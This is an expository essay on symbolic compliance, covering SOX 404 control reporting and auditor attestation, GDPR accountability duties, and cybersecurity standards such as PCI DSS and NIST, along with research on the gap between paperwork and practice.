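A restatement is a company's correction of financial statements it has already published. If the error was material, the controls did not prevent it or catch it before publication. The error is strong evidence that the controls failed, but it does not quite prove a material weakness, because reasonable assurance allows for an occasional error in a sound system. The PCAOB's standard lists a restatement as an indicator of a material weakness.

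Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied firms that had restated their accounts to correct errors that could be linked to control weaknesses. They checked what each firm had said about its controls when it published the faulty accounts. Only 32.4 percent had reported a material weakness, and that share fell over time. Most of the others, and their auditors, had declared the controls effective.

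In an invented group of 1,000 companies, 100 have a weakness that will lead to a restatement, and 32 of those report it. If no other company reports a weakness, 968 companies report effective controls, and 68 of them are wrong. A clean report should therefore lower an investor's estimate of a company's restatement risk only from 10 percent, the rate for the whole group, to about 7 percent.

Researchers can rarely count symbolic compliance, but they can here because every firm in the sample had made a formal statement that later events could contradict. The count does not distinguish controls that existed only on paper from controls that employees carried out but that had no effect. A wrong report also does not show that management lied, since management may never have found the weakness.

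Rice and Weber tried to separate failures to detect a weakness from failures to disclose it, and concluded that incentives affect whether firms report a weakness. Larger firms were less likely to report one, as were firms that needed outside capital, paid their auditors more for non-audit services, or used one of the largest audit firms. Firms were more likely to report a weakness if the auditor had put in more effort, if the auditor or management had recently changed, or if the firm was in poor financial health or had had reporting problems before.

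A smaller study, *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls*, found a similar pattern using a different method. It compared 56 companies that amended their 2004 control reports to admit a material weakness with 344 companies that had disclosed one in their original reports. The companies that amended their reports tended to be larger, to use one of the Big Four audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and to spend a larger share of their auditor's fees on non-audit services. The pattern is more credible because both studies found it, but both cover the early years of section 404.

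The result for large audit firms has another possible explanation. Rice and Weber point out that the auditor influences whether a company restates at all, so large firms' clients that restate may be unusual. Companies that restate may also differ from those whose weaknesses never caused a known error. The 32.4 percent therefore covers only failures that came to light, and the share among all companies with weak controls could be higher or lower.

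### The penalty for reporting a weakness

Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, found no sign that companies that stayed silent about a weakness and later restated their accounts suffered more than companies that had given warning. Where the two groups differed, the companies that had given warning usually fared worse, even though the silent companies had apparently filed false reports.

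The American Accounting Association's press release *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* describes a study of 659 companies that restated their financial statements between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Before restating, 134 had reported material weaknesses and 525 had not. When they restated, 314 of the 525 acknowledged weaknesses. So 30 percent of the companies that admitted a weakness at some point had done so in time to warn investors, which is close to Rice and Weber's earlier figure.

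The table gives the estimated increase in the likelihood of four consequences for companies that had reported a weakness in advance, compared with those that had not.

| Consequence after the restatement | Increase in likelihood |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | about 6% |
| Class action lawsuit | 5 to 10% |
| Departure of the chief executive or chief financial officer within a year | 15 to 26% |
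| Change of auditor | 6 to 9% |

Rice and colleagues controlled for the size and duration of the misstatement and for the stock market's reaction to the restatement. The pattern remained when they looked only at cases with evidence of intentional misstatement. Their explanation is that a published warning makes it hard for managers to claim afterward that they did not know about the problem. An SEC lawyer or a plaintiff's lawyer who has to prove that managers knew can start with the company's own report.

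The comparison includes only companies that restated their accounts. It leaves out any company that reported a weakness, repaired it and never misstated its accounts, and such a company may have gained from its candor. The companies that reported weaknesses may also have had worse controls than those that did not, in ways the study could not measure. The results therefore show that a company gained no visible protection from having reported a weakness if its accounts later proved wrong, but they do not show that reporting one is a bad decision overall.

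That is enough to create a poor incentive. A manager who finds a weakness can often repair it quietly and gain most of the benefit without leaving a public record. The law allows this up to a point, because the annual assessment describes the controls on the last day of the fiscal year, and a repair in October can make the December report true. But if the repair is unfinished at year end, the manager has to choose between admitting the weakness and filing a false report that apparently carries no extra penalty. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the expected penalty for claiming compliance without achieving it is close to zero.

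Rice and colleagues want the SEC to treat an unjustified claim of effective controls as a misleading statement to investors, which federal law already forbids. They concede that strict enforcement would be hard because assessing controls involves judgment.

### What a reported weakness predicts

Control reports are not purely symbolic, because a reported weakness helps predict a company's later problems. The SEC cites studies that connect ineffective controls with more restatements, lower-quality earnings figures, more insider trading and less accurate analyst forecasts. Investors also appear to demand a higher return from companies with weak controls, which raises those companies' cost of capital.

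Ege and colleagues examined auditors' opinions on internal control from 2004 to 2007 and found that companies with a material weakness were more likely to have a fraud come to light later. Weak controls may have given managers the opportunity, or managers who were careless about controls may also have been less honest. Either way, the auditor's opinion was a useful warning. In a press release from the American Accounting Association (2017), Ege suggested that the link with fraud might help explain why firms are reluctant to report weaknesses. He declined to say whether the finding justified keeping section 404(b), because the study had not considered the provision's cost, but he thought legislators should "think extra hard" before cutting it back.

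These findings are compatible with Rice and Weber's. A report of a material weakness is informative because companies have little reason to make one up. A report of effective controls is much less informative, because companies with good controls file one, but so do most companies whose failures later come to light.

This makes trends in reported weaknesses hard to interpret. The number declined after the first years of section 404, and regulators wondered whether controls had improved or companies had become less forthcoming. Better controls probably do not account for the whole decline, because the share of restating firms that had warned of weak controls beforehand was also falling.

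### What the auditor's attestation adds and what it costs

In a 2011 study, SEC staff concluded that auditors who tested controls generally found deficiencies that management had not disclosed. In a survey from 2008 and 2009, corporate insiders said that the benefits of auditor attestation outweighed the costs, especially once they had experience with it. Companies without an attestation report ineffective controls more often than companies with one, and this difference has persisted in recent years. Attestation may have improved controls at the companies required to have it. But smaller, younger and loss-making companies tend to have weaker controls anyway, and they are also the most likely to be exempt.

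A 2020 rule change allowed a better comparison. The SEC exempted companies from the attestation requirement if they had annual revenue below $100 million and met a limit on the market value of their shares, and many of them stopped obtaining attestations. A study the SEC cites compared them with companies still under the requirement and found no significant difference in how often management reported material weaknesses or in the quality of financial reporting.

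This is the best evidence against mandatory attestation, because it follows similar companies through a change they did not choose. But part of it relies on the weaknesses that managers chose to report, and Rice and Weber's results suggest that managers miss or omit most of the serious ones. Auditors had also examined the exempt companies' controls until recently, and some errors take years to surface. The study makes a large, quick deterioration unlikely, at least among small companies, but it is weaker evidence against a slow decline.

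Even at an exempt company, an auditor conducting an ordinary audit of the financial statements must understand the controls, evaluate the design of the relevant ones and find out whether the company has put them in place. The auditor may also test whether they work, but usually doesn't have to. If the auditor finds a material weakness, he or she must report it in writing to management and the audit committee. At the pump company, an auditor without an attestation duty might confirm that the controller's checklist exists and makes sense, and then check some December sales directly, without testing whether the controller carried out her review all year.

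The cost of an attestation is uncertain because companies do not publish it separately from the rest of the audit fee. In 2019, the SEC estimated it at $210,000 per company per year. In 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, studied 98 companies that had lost their exemption and found that their audit fees rose by a median of about $219,000, partly because of the attestation. A 2017 study estimated the increase at 8.8 percent of the fee, or roughly $100,000, not counting outside consultants and the company's own staff time.

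Fewer than 6 percent of exempt companies voluntarily obtained an attestation in 2024. The SEC reads this as a sign that most companies do not find it worth the money, but adds that companies may ignore benefits that go to others, such as investors' general confidence in published accounts. Managers who suspect a weakness may also avoid an attestation because it could expose the problem.

### Whether the auditors do the work

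An attestation can be symbolic too, if the auditor signs an opinion without testing enough to support it. The PCAOB looks for this by inspecting a selection of audits each year, mostly ones that seem risky. Part I.A of an inspection report covers audits in which the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion on the financial statements, the internal controls or both.

According to *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), inspectors found such deficiencies in 26 percent of the Big Four audits they reviewed in both 2022 and 2023. The rate fell to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports 2025 rates of 34 percent at BDO and 33 percent at Grant Thornton, the next two firms. The PCAOB reviewed 64 audits at each Big Four firm in 2025, so the 8 percent rate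 represents about 20 of 256 audits. These rates combine the two kinds of opinion, so they do not show how often an opinion on controls lacked support.

Bramwell (2026) reported in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* that, in October 2026, the PCAOB's staff said the improvement extended across a broad range of firms. The sharp fall at the Big Four is harder to interpret, because progress sped up as the rate approached zero, when one would expect it to slow, and because the regulator was changing at the same time. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July 2025, and Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* describes a new chair and a newly constituted board that year.

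Enforcement also fell. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) counted 39 actions against auditors by the SEC and the PCAOB in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. Monetary sanctions fell 66 percent. The PCAOB had brought 84 percent of its actions before Williams left. None of this shows that inspectors became more lenient. The audits they reviewed in 2025 were typically of 2024 accounts, and the firms may have been responding to several years of pressure from the earlier board. But a deficiency rate depends on the inspectors as well as the auditors, and these figures are not enough to separate their effects.

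The Center for Audit Quality, the audit profession's own association, stresses in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that a deficiency means missing evidence and does not imply that the accounts were wrong. Only one of the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement. That is a good reason not to read an 8 percent deficiency rate as an 8 percent error rate. It is weaker evidence that the audits were sound, because an error has to be found before it can be restated, and an auditor who gathered too little evidence is less likely to find it.

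The PCAOB has meanwhile loosened its rules on how audit firms check their own quality, which it adopted in 2024 as a standard called QC 1000. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a proposal to rescind parts of the standard, including a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control systems. The SEC approved amendments to the standard in November 2026, and the standard takes effect on December 15 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

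### A proposal to exempt most companies

In May 2026, the SEC proposed a much larger change. A company now generally needs an attestation once its public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, reaches $75 million, unless its revenue is low. The proposal would raise the threshold to $2 billion and exempt every company for its first five years of public reporting. The SEC estimates that 1,596 companies would become exempt, or about 60 percent of those that now need an attestation. The companies still under the full requirements would account for 93.5 percent of total public float. According to Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company Framework*, the SEC could adopt the rule as early as the first half of 2027.

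Together, the newly exempt companies would save about $335 million a year if each saved $210,000, the SEC's 2019 estimate. The actual savings may be higher, because these companies are larger than the ones behind that estimate. Audit firms have a financial interest in their objections, because they stand to lose more than $400 million in fees, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026).

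The SEC accepts that some benefits of attestation would disappear, but it expects the loss to be smaller at these companies than at the ones already exempt, because these companies are more established, more analysts and journalists follow them, and some studies find fewer control deficiencies among them. However, Rice and Weber found that among companies known to have had weaknesses, the larger ones were less likely to report them, so a low rate of reported deficiencies at large companies may come partly from underreporting. Some commenters supported the proposal with research on earlier exemptions for low-revenue companies, which found more investment and no detectable harm to reporting. Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal* notes, however, that the researchers cautioned against extending their findings.

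Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects in a comment letter that many of the companies that would become exempt are not small. GE Vernova, for example, has a public float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees. It would no longer need its auditor to attest to its controls, because it separated from General Electric and has reported on its own for less than five years. Georgiev also rejects the SEC's emphasis on the share of the market that stays covered, because securities law protects investors in each company rather than treating the market as one portfolio. He doubts that the SEC has the authority for so large a change. Congress exempted companies below a certain filing category and let the SEC define that category, and the SEC would now use its definition to exempt most public companies.

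In a related proposal, the New York Stock Exchange would give newly listed companies five years instead of one to set up an internal audit function, the staff who check controls on management's behalf. Mondaq's *NYSE Proposes Extending Internal Audit Function Transition Period* lists the safeguards the exchange considers sufficient in the meantime, including the auditor's attestation under section 404(b). If both proposals take effect, a company could spend its first five years on the exchange with neither an internal audit function nor an attestation, leaving investors to rely mainly on management's own statement that the controls work.

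## The GDPR and the duty to take appropriate measures

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to take "appropriate" measures to protect personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person, and to be able to show a regulator that they comply. Organizations must report certain security breaches, but they do not have to announce that they collect more data than they need, and the people whose data they collect may never find out. The GDPR lacks the check that exists under Sarbanes-Oxley, where a company publishes a yearly assessment of its own controls and a later restatement of its accounts can contradict that assessment.

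The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. It replaced a 1995 directive whose lack of effect had raised widespread concern, according to *Narrowing Data Protection's Enforcement Gap* (Lancieri, 2022). National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR and can fine organizations that break it.

### What the duties require

Suppose a company is building an app that maps its users' runs. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, it must specify its purposes for collecting location data, collect only what it needs for those purposes, and keep the data in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Article 5(2), the accountability principle, makes the company responsible for following the principles in Article 5 and requires it to be able to show that it does.

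Articles 24, 25 and 32 require appropriate technical and organizational measures. Article 24 applies to everything the company does with personal data. Article 25 covers product design and default settings, so the app should not make a run public unless the runner chooses to. Article 32 covers security, such as encryption. None of these articles specifies how much protection is enough. Which measures are appropriate depends on the risk to people, and under Articles 25 and 32 the company may also consider the available technology and the cost.

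Other duties require a document or an appointment. Article 30 requires a record of what personal data the company uses, why, and who receives it. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before the company starts any processing likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment must describe the planned processing, consider whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures to address them.

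Articles 37 to 39 require some organizations, including companies whose core activities involve monitoring people regularly and on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises on the law and monitors compliance. Managers must involve the officer in all data protection matters. They may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalize the officer for doing it.

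| Duty | What a regulator can check on paper | What the paper leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability (Article 5(2)) | Whether the company has evidence to show | Whether the evidence matches what it does with the data |
| Appropriate measures (24, 25, 32) | Whether policies and security plans exist | Whether the measures are adequate for the risk |
| Records (30) | Whether the record exists and has the required contents | Whether it lists all the data the company uses |
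| Impact assessment (35) | Whether the company wrote one in time and included every part | Whether it judged the risks honestly and changed the product |
| Data protection officer (37 to 39) | Whether the company appointed one, and to whom the officer reports | Whether managers consult the officer early enough and listen |

The maximum fine for violating the principles in Article 5 is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is twice the maximum for failing to keep a required record, carry out an impact assessment or appoint a data protection officer. But in Coglianese and Lazer's model, the expected penalty also depends on the probability of detection, and a regulator can detect a missing record much more easily than excessive collection of location data.

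### How risk to people became risk to the company

In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) argues that privacy law is undergoing the legal endogeneity that Edelman found in employment law. He interviewed privacy professionals, lawyers, engineers and executives of firms that sell compliance software. He also attended industry conferences, watched product demonstrations, joined webinars and read the trade literature, because people may describe their own work too favorably to a researcher.

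The GDPR requires companies to assess the risk their use of data creates for individuals. Waldman found that in much of the industry's material, "risk" meant risk to the company. One company lawyer told him that many of the privacy risk programs he had seen dealt more with fines, lawsuits and the embarrassment of testifying before Congress than with risk to individuals. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a trade group, helped publish a study that prioritized the GDPR's requirements by how much noncompliance would endanger the company.

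These two kinds of risk can differ greatly. If the running app keeps years of location data, a leak could reveal where thousands of people live and when they are out, yet the company faces little danger if regulators rarely investigate small app makers. Waldman accepts that talking about corporate risk has advantages, because the threat of a 4 percent fine gets executives' attention and gives privacy staff some influence. But it also directs the staff's effort toward whatever is most likely to get the company into trouble.

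Software vendors encouraged the same approach. The IAPP's directory of privacy vendors grew from 51 companies in 2017 to 192 in 2018. The vendors sold templates, checklists and automated records, which software can produce far more easily than it can judge whether a company needs the data it collects. One product was called "GDPR Accelerator", and another promised to reduce the time and cost of preparing for audits.

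Waldman regards several common structures as symbolic, or as likely to become so:

- **Privacy policies.** Companies publish them as the law requires, but few people read them. He cites an estimate that reading the policy of every website one visits would take 244 hours a year. Surveys also find that many people wrongly believe a site with a privacy policy does not share their information.
- **Checklists.** A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". The employee added that the privacy team had not stopped the engineers from doing their work.
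- **Outside assessments.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main privacy regulator in the United States, ordered Google in 2011 to obtain regular assessments of its privacy program. The first assessor concluded that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks, and cited Google's own answers as evidence. The public copy is redacted, however, so it may leave out other evidence.
- **Officers and impact assessments.** Waldman considers both important, but thinks an officer without influence over product design, or an assessment that a company treats as an end in itself, would protect nobody.

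Eleven of the thirteen compliance professionals Waldman asked agreed with an executive who said, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". He takes this as a sign that records are replacing compliance. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because Article 5(2) requires companies to be able to demonstrate compliance, so even a company that protected its customers well could truthfully say the same thing. Waldman also criticizes the British regulator for advising companies that records would help them demonstrate compliance, but this advice largely restates the law. To tell a useful record from an empty one, a researcher would need to know whether keeping it ever changed what the company did with data.

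### How far the interviews reach

Most of the interviews Waldman quotes took place between 2016 and 2018, and many of the people he quotes worked in the United States. The former Google employee spoke to him in April 2016, more than two years before the GDPR took effect. That interview is evidence of how privacy reviews worked at one company, but not of how companies apply the GDPR. Waldman found some participants through earlier ones and the rest at conferences or through mailing lists, so eleven out of thirteen is not an estimate for the whole profession.

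Waldman's evidence is weakest on deference. Krieger and colleagues could count how often judges accepted an employer's structures without examining them, but Waldman says it was too early to assess this in privacy law. Most of his examples concern the FTC. He argues that the GDPR itself incorporates industry structures by requiring officers and assessments. But lawmakers who require an assessment are doing something different from a judge who mistakes one for proof of good conduct. Waldman also writes that an assessment can protect a company from liability for high-risk uses of data, but Article 35 contains no such exemption.

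In a later article, *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, Waldman describes another way company practice may become law. American lawmakers had recently introduced dozens of comprehensive privacy bills in Congress and 28 states, and most combined individual rights with internal compliance procedures. He argues that people who complete assessments and hire privacy officers come to see these activities as privacy law itself, and that lawmakers then write them into statutes. The bills are consistent with this argument, but also with the simpler explanation that lawmakers copied the GDPR or California's privacy law. Waldman attributes that explanation to other scholars and considers it incomplete.

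Some practitioners reject his view of assessments. In Axios' *The privacy smokescreen*, Al Gidari, a lawyer who represented Google in the FTC's 2011 investigation, says that assessments work well inside companies because employees lose their jobs and companies face prosecution when they fail. He adds that a company with dozens of products could not formally audit all of them regularly, which is a real constraint on any proposal for full audits. He gives no figures to show that assessments work well, and the claim fits poorly with his own complaint that penalties are too low. He notes that Facebook's share price rose when the FTC fined the company $5 billion in 2019.

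Waldman's 2021 book *Industry unbound* draws on more than 100 interviews. In a review of the same name, Douglas (2022) finds the book's account of the industry compelling, but asks what would be enough if following the law as regulators and companies understand it is not. She says Waldman leaves this standard "largely unarticulated".

Waldman (2020) would judge managers by whether a new product collects the least data necessary, uses it for a single purpose, makes people's rights easy to exercise and avoids "dark patterns", which are designs that steer people toward choices they might not otherwise make. An outsider can test some of these criteria, but others require the same kind of judgment as the GDPR does. *SoK* (Birrell, Rodolitz and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which software developers applied the principle of collecting as little data as possible inconsistently, and struggled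 with it because they could not be sure how the data might later be useful.

Bamberger and Mulligan, whose research Waldman summarizes, give a more favorable account of privacy officers. The chief privacy officers they interviewed had a reputation as leaders in the field. They treated legal rules as a minimum, and several of the Americans described themselves as stewards of people's data. Waldman does not dispute their sincerity, but in his own interviews he found that engineers often made privacy decisions case by case and put speed and efficiency first. Both accounts can be true, because an officer may care a great deal about privacy and still have little effect on the product. Officers with a reputation as leaders are also likely to be more committed than average.

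One former privacy officer told Waldman that an officer who pushed the chief executive too far could lose any say in important decisions. The GDPR tries to protect data protection officers from such pressure, but it gives them the power to advise and monitor, not to veto decisions. Another privacy officer found it harder to argue for privacy inside the company when the legal duty was vague, and wanted lawmakers to state specific requirements so that officers could tell executives the company had no choice.

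### What researchers can measure from outside

Computer scientists have tested compliance without relying on what companies report. Birrell and colleagues reviewed 270 papers on internet privacy laws, 87 percent of which dealt with the GDPR. In 160 of them, researchers measured how organizations implemented the legal requirements. They scanned websites automatically, recorded the data that apps sent and asked companies for copies of personal data. The table gives some of the results.

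| What researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|
| Checked cookie banners against the GDPR's standard for consent | 54 to 95% fell short |
| Asked websites for a copy of personal data | 34 to 46% missed the legal deadline in two studies |
| Made the same request to mobile apps | 19 to 28% failed to deal with it within 30 days |
| Asked hundreds of online services for data in a form that another service could use | 25 to 30% missed the deadline, and 40 to 50% of the file formats did not meet the requirements |
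| Compared apps' behavior with their privacy policies | 42 to 78% showed at least one inconsistency |

Estimates of the share of privacy policies that break the GDPR's transparency rules range from about a third to 97 percent. They vary because the studies used different samples, dates and tests, and partly because a policy can fail on one required item and satisfy the rest.

Cookie banners are the most closely studied case. Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, and many let companies track that person across sites. A separate EU directive requires consent for certain kinds of cookies, and the GDPR defines what counts as consent. In several studies, 20 to 37 percent of banners offered no choice or only a button to accept. Removing the option to refuse from a banner's first page raised consent rates by 20 to 30 percentage points.

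Many websites buy their banners from specialist vendors, but this does not ensure compliance. In one study, 38 percent of these vendors offered only designs that nudged visitors. In another, 82.5 percent of websites using a vendor's banner set at least one cookie that the banner did not cover. These findings support Waldman's suspicion of compliance software without relying on interviews.

Lancieri cites a 2019 study of 2,000 prominent European websites, in which 92 percent tracked visitors before giving any notice and 85 percent maintained or increased tracking after the visitor opted out. He counted 22 independent empirical studies of the GDPR and California's privacy law and concluded that none had found meaningful compliance, though "meaningful" is his own judgment and the studies covered only the first few years of each law. However, Birrell and colleagues report that visitors who opt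 out of cookies receive fewer of them.

These methods work badly for duties companies carry out in private. Birrell and colleagues found that computer scientists had studied record keeping only in narrow ways, such as measuring how much the extra logging slows a database. Three projects had briefly considered impact assessments or similar exercises. The failures in the table therefore do not show that records and assessments are useless. A company could produce a careful assessment of its app and buy a bad cookie banner, or the reverse. Researchers would have to compare products before and after an assessment to find out whether assessments reduce the data companies collect.

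### Changes in practice and their costs

Several research teams compared tracking before and after the GDPR took effect. Websites used fewer third-party cookies and services at first, but there was no significant long-term drop. Researchers also found no significant change in tracking by mobile apps.

Other practices did change. One study found 40 percent less cookie syncing, in which tracking companies match their separate identifiers for the same person. Android apps requested fewer permissions for sensitive functions, and many used their permissions less often. Transmission of personal data without encryption fell by 9 percent, though 39 percent of top Android apps still sent data this way. Websites on sensitive subjects such as health and religion tracked visitors less in Europe than elsewhere, though they still tracked them.

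These results suggest that the GDPR produced more than paperwork. However, the law may not have caused all of the change seen in before-and-after comparisons, because technology companies were also changing their browsers and phone software in those years.

The GDPR also had drawbacks. Several studies found that the market for third-party web services became more concentrated after it took effect, so the largest providers may have gained from a law that was partly meant to restrain them. Three widely used database systems became two to five times slower when the information needed to enforce limits on data use was added. In another study, industry experts said that restrictions on sensitive data had left them without the information about race they needed to detect racial bias in their machine learning systems, and that they had stopped trying.

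### Broken rules and rules that fail to protect

A website that sets tracking cookies after a visitor refuses them breaks the rules. This is policy-practice decoupling, because the site offers a choice and then ignores it. Clear guidance makes violations easier to find. The British regulator's examples of valid consent include "a binary choice presented with equal prominence", and anyone can check for that by looking at the banner. But the failure rates for banners suggest that a rule can be easy to check and still go widely unenforced. In one study that Birrell and colleagues reviewed, telling website operators that their banners broke the law did not consistently lead to better banners.

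Full compliance might still do little for privacy. If every banner had two equal buttons and every site respected the answer, people would still have to choose on site after site, usually without knowing what the tracking companies would do with their data. Many European users already say they are tired of banners. Birrell and colleagues describe a growing consensus among researchers that it is a mistake to rely on individuals to protect themselves by reading notices and making choices. This is a case of means-ends decoupling, so getting more websites to comply would not solve the problem.

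Privacy policies and access requests show the same difficulty. After the GDPR took effect, many companies revised their policies to include information about people's rights. Many policies also became longer, and one study found them harder to read. When people ask for their data, companies often send files in formats designed for computers, which some recipients cannot open and many cannot interpret.

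Answering a request for personal data can harm privacy. Researchers impersonating other people obtained personal data from 15 of 55 organizations in one test and 60 of 150 in another. An organization that sends someone's data to an impostor within 30 days meets the deadline for responding but causes a data breach.

### Weak enforcement and the proposed remedies

Lancieri attributes the low rates of compliance mainly to two causes. Companies know far more about their use of data than customers or regulators do, and the dominant platforms have the money to fight lawsuits and influence policy. Regulators also lack staff and funds. More than 18 months after the GDPR took effect, the Irish data protection authority examined the cookies of 38 large organizations and found that 92 percent did not comply. By the end of 2020, some of the law's strongest supporters feared that it was becoming a "fantasy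 law".

Lancieri recommends rewarding whistleblowers, funding independent organizations that can investigate companies, and making regulators more open about their own work. These measures suit violations that somebody inside the company knows about, such as the running app secretly selling location data, which an employee could report. But an employee would have nothing to report if the app asked for consent exactly as the law requires and its users agreed without understanding what they were accepting.

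Waldman proposes, among other reforms, replacing the FTC's assessments with independent audits modeled on Sarbanes-Oxley. Executives would sign the results and face penalties if they misled regulators. He is not sure this would be enough, because private firms would still do much of the regulator's work. Sarbanes-Oxley itself gives another reason for doubt, because companies with weak controls often reported that their controls were effective. A company that wrongly certified its privacy program would be even harder to catch, since there would usually be nothing like a financial restatement to expose the error.

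## Cybersecurity and the duty to keep reasonable security

A data breach can expose weak security much as a restatement exposes weak financial controls, and many laws require organizations to report breaches. But breaches are a poorer test, because a company can go years without one despite weak security or suffer one despite good security. Regulators who enforce a duty of "reasonable", "adequate" or "appropriate" security therefore look mainly at the measures an organization has put in place.

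### Why a year without a breach proves little

Reported breaches are rare at any one organization. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter*, counted 938 breaches at American hospitals from 2005 to 2013, or about two a year for every 100 hospitals. Suppose a well-protected hospital has a 2 percent chance of a breach each year and a badly protected one has a 4 percent chance. If an inspector initially thinks a hospital is equally likely to be either kind, a year without a breach should lower the inspector's estimate of the chance that it is badly protected only from 50 percent to 49.5 percent. Ten such years should lower it only to 45 percent.

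Many breaches also go undetected. Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that organizations discover only one in ten. A hospital that monitors its network closely may therefore report more breaches than one that does little monitoring.

Attackers can also study a security rule for what it leaves out. For *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) consulted an expert who had helped write the security standards for the North American power grid. He pointed out that smaller power producers face fewer requirements, and that attackers can use public information to find those facilities and exploit gaps in protection that the facilities may have.

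### How "reasonable" came to mean following a standard

The security rule under HIPAA, the American law on health data, requires hospitals to protect patient data but does not name any technology they must use. Each hospital decides which measures are reasonable and appropriate. Managers may therefore be unsure whether they have done enough, which makes a published list of controls or an outside certificate attractive. The table describes four common examples.

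| Standard or report | Whom it is for | What an assessor looks at |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Organizations that handle payment card data | Whether they meet a detailed list of controls written by the card industry |
| SOC 2 | Service providers, such as cloud companies | Whether their controls satisfy criteria set by the American accountants' professional body |
| ISO 27001 | Any organization | Whether it has a working system for managing security risks |
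| NIST SP 800-171 | Contractors that hold sensitive federal information | Whether they meet 110 security requirements |

Choi (2025) notes in *NISTs Software UnStandards* that commentators have begun to treat standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, as a simple way to satisfy a "reasonable" duty of care. A 2018 Ohio law shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they implement appropriate controls, such as NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework.

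This partly resembles Edelman's legal endogeneity. Card companies wrote PCI DSS, and a committee drawn from 30 companies and municipalities oversees the security standards for the power grid. NIST, however, is part of the government, so regulated organizations are not alone in shaping the accepted idea of good security. NIST has also insisted that compliance programs were never meant to be audit checklists, but all four experts who advised Stevens and colleagues had seen auditors use them that way, line by line.

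The complaint about checklists is old. *COMMAND* (2022) traces American attempts at security standards to the Defense Department's "Orange Book" of 1983. It argues that compliance under the book's international successor became more about paperwork and probably drew resources away from security.

Written standards can also preserve bad advice. Experts once told organizations to make people change their passwords regularly, but this encourages people to write them down near their desks. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of 135 American and Canadian colleges and universities with four NIST standards. Many still made passwords expire, contrary to NIST's advice. The Internal Revenue Service required expiring passwords in its own security standard, so an agency that handled tax data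 had to follow the outdated practice to comply.

Many organizations do not meet the standards. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) describes PCI DSS as comprehensive but finds a big gap between its text and its enforcement. The card industry leaves much of the enforcement to the banks that process merchants' card payments. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025) argues that even when a bank knows a merchant is breaking the rules, the merchant can often keep accepting cards and pay only small penalties. It recommends independent monitoring and telling cardholders which merchants comply. These remedies address policy-practice decoupling, but they assume that following the standard would make a merchant secure.

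### What perfect compliance leaves open

Stevens and colleagues tested that assumption by asking what security problems would remain if an organization perfectly followed every line of three standards. The standards were IRS Publication 1075, which protects federal tax information; PCI DSS; and CIP 007-6, a power grid standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

Six researchers with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security reviewed the standards. At least three read each standard independently, recorded every passage they thought could leave an organization exposed, and rated the likelihood and severity of each problem. They discarded any problem they could not agree on. They then asked four experts who worked with the standards to assess a sample of the findings. An expert "confirmed" a problem if it existed in their own organization or they had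 seen it elsewhere, and called it "plausible" if it could occur elsewhere.

| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Rated high or extremely high risk | Experts' assessment of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | 309 | 81 | 15 | 17 confirmed, 1 plausible, 2 rejected |
| PCI DSS | 851 | 46 | 8 | 18 confirmed, 2 plausible |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | 79 | 21 | 5 | 1 confirmed, 7 plausible, 1 rejected |

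The researchers found 148 problems in all. The tax standard describes how to restore a system from a backup after an attack but does not require technicians to check the backup first, so they could reinstall the attacker's software along with the data. PCI DSS requires merchants to hire testers who try to break in, but sets no deadline for fixing the weaknesses they find. The power standard requires companies to keep activity logs for 90 days, although skilled intruders can go unnoticed in a network for years.

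Some rules even discourage protection. Two sections of PCI DSS add audit checks only if a merchant has installed a particular safeguard. A merchant without the safeguard cannot fail those checks, so a cautious manager might decide not to install it.

These are examples of means-ends decoupling, and the remedy is to change the standard. The working group on the next version of PCI DSS addressed one of the problems by extending the standard's rules beyond the part of the network that holds card data. Stevens and colleagues also tried to contact the IRS nine times over three months, but received only automated replies.

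The study shows that compliant organizations can still be exposed, but not how often attackers exploit the gaps, because the researchers did not measure breaches. Only one or two experts assessed each standard, and the sample was skewed toward the problems the researchers considered most serious. The evidence is weaker for the power grid, where the expert confirmed one of nine problems. He said other standards in the same series covered some of the gaps, and the researchers had deliberately read each document on its own.

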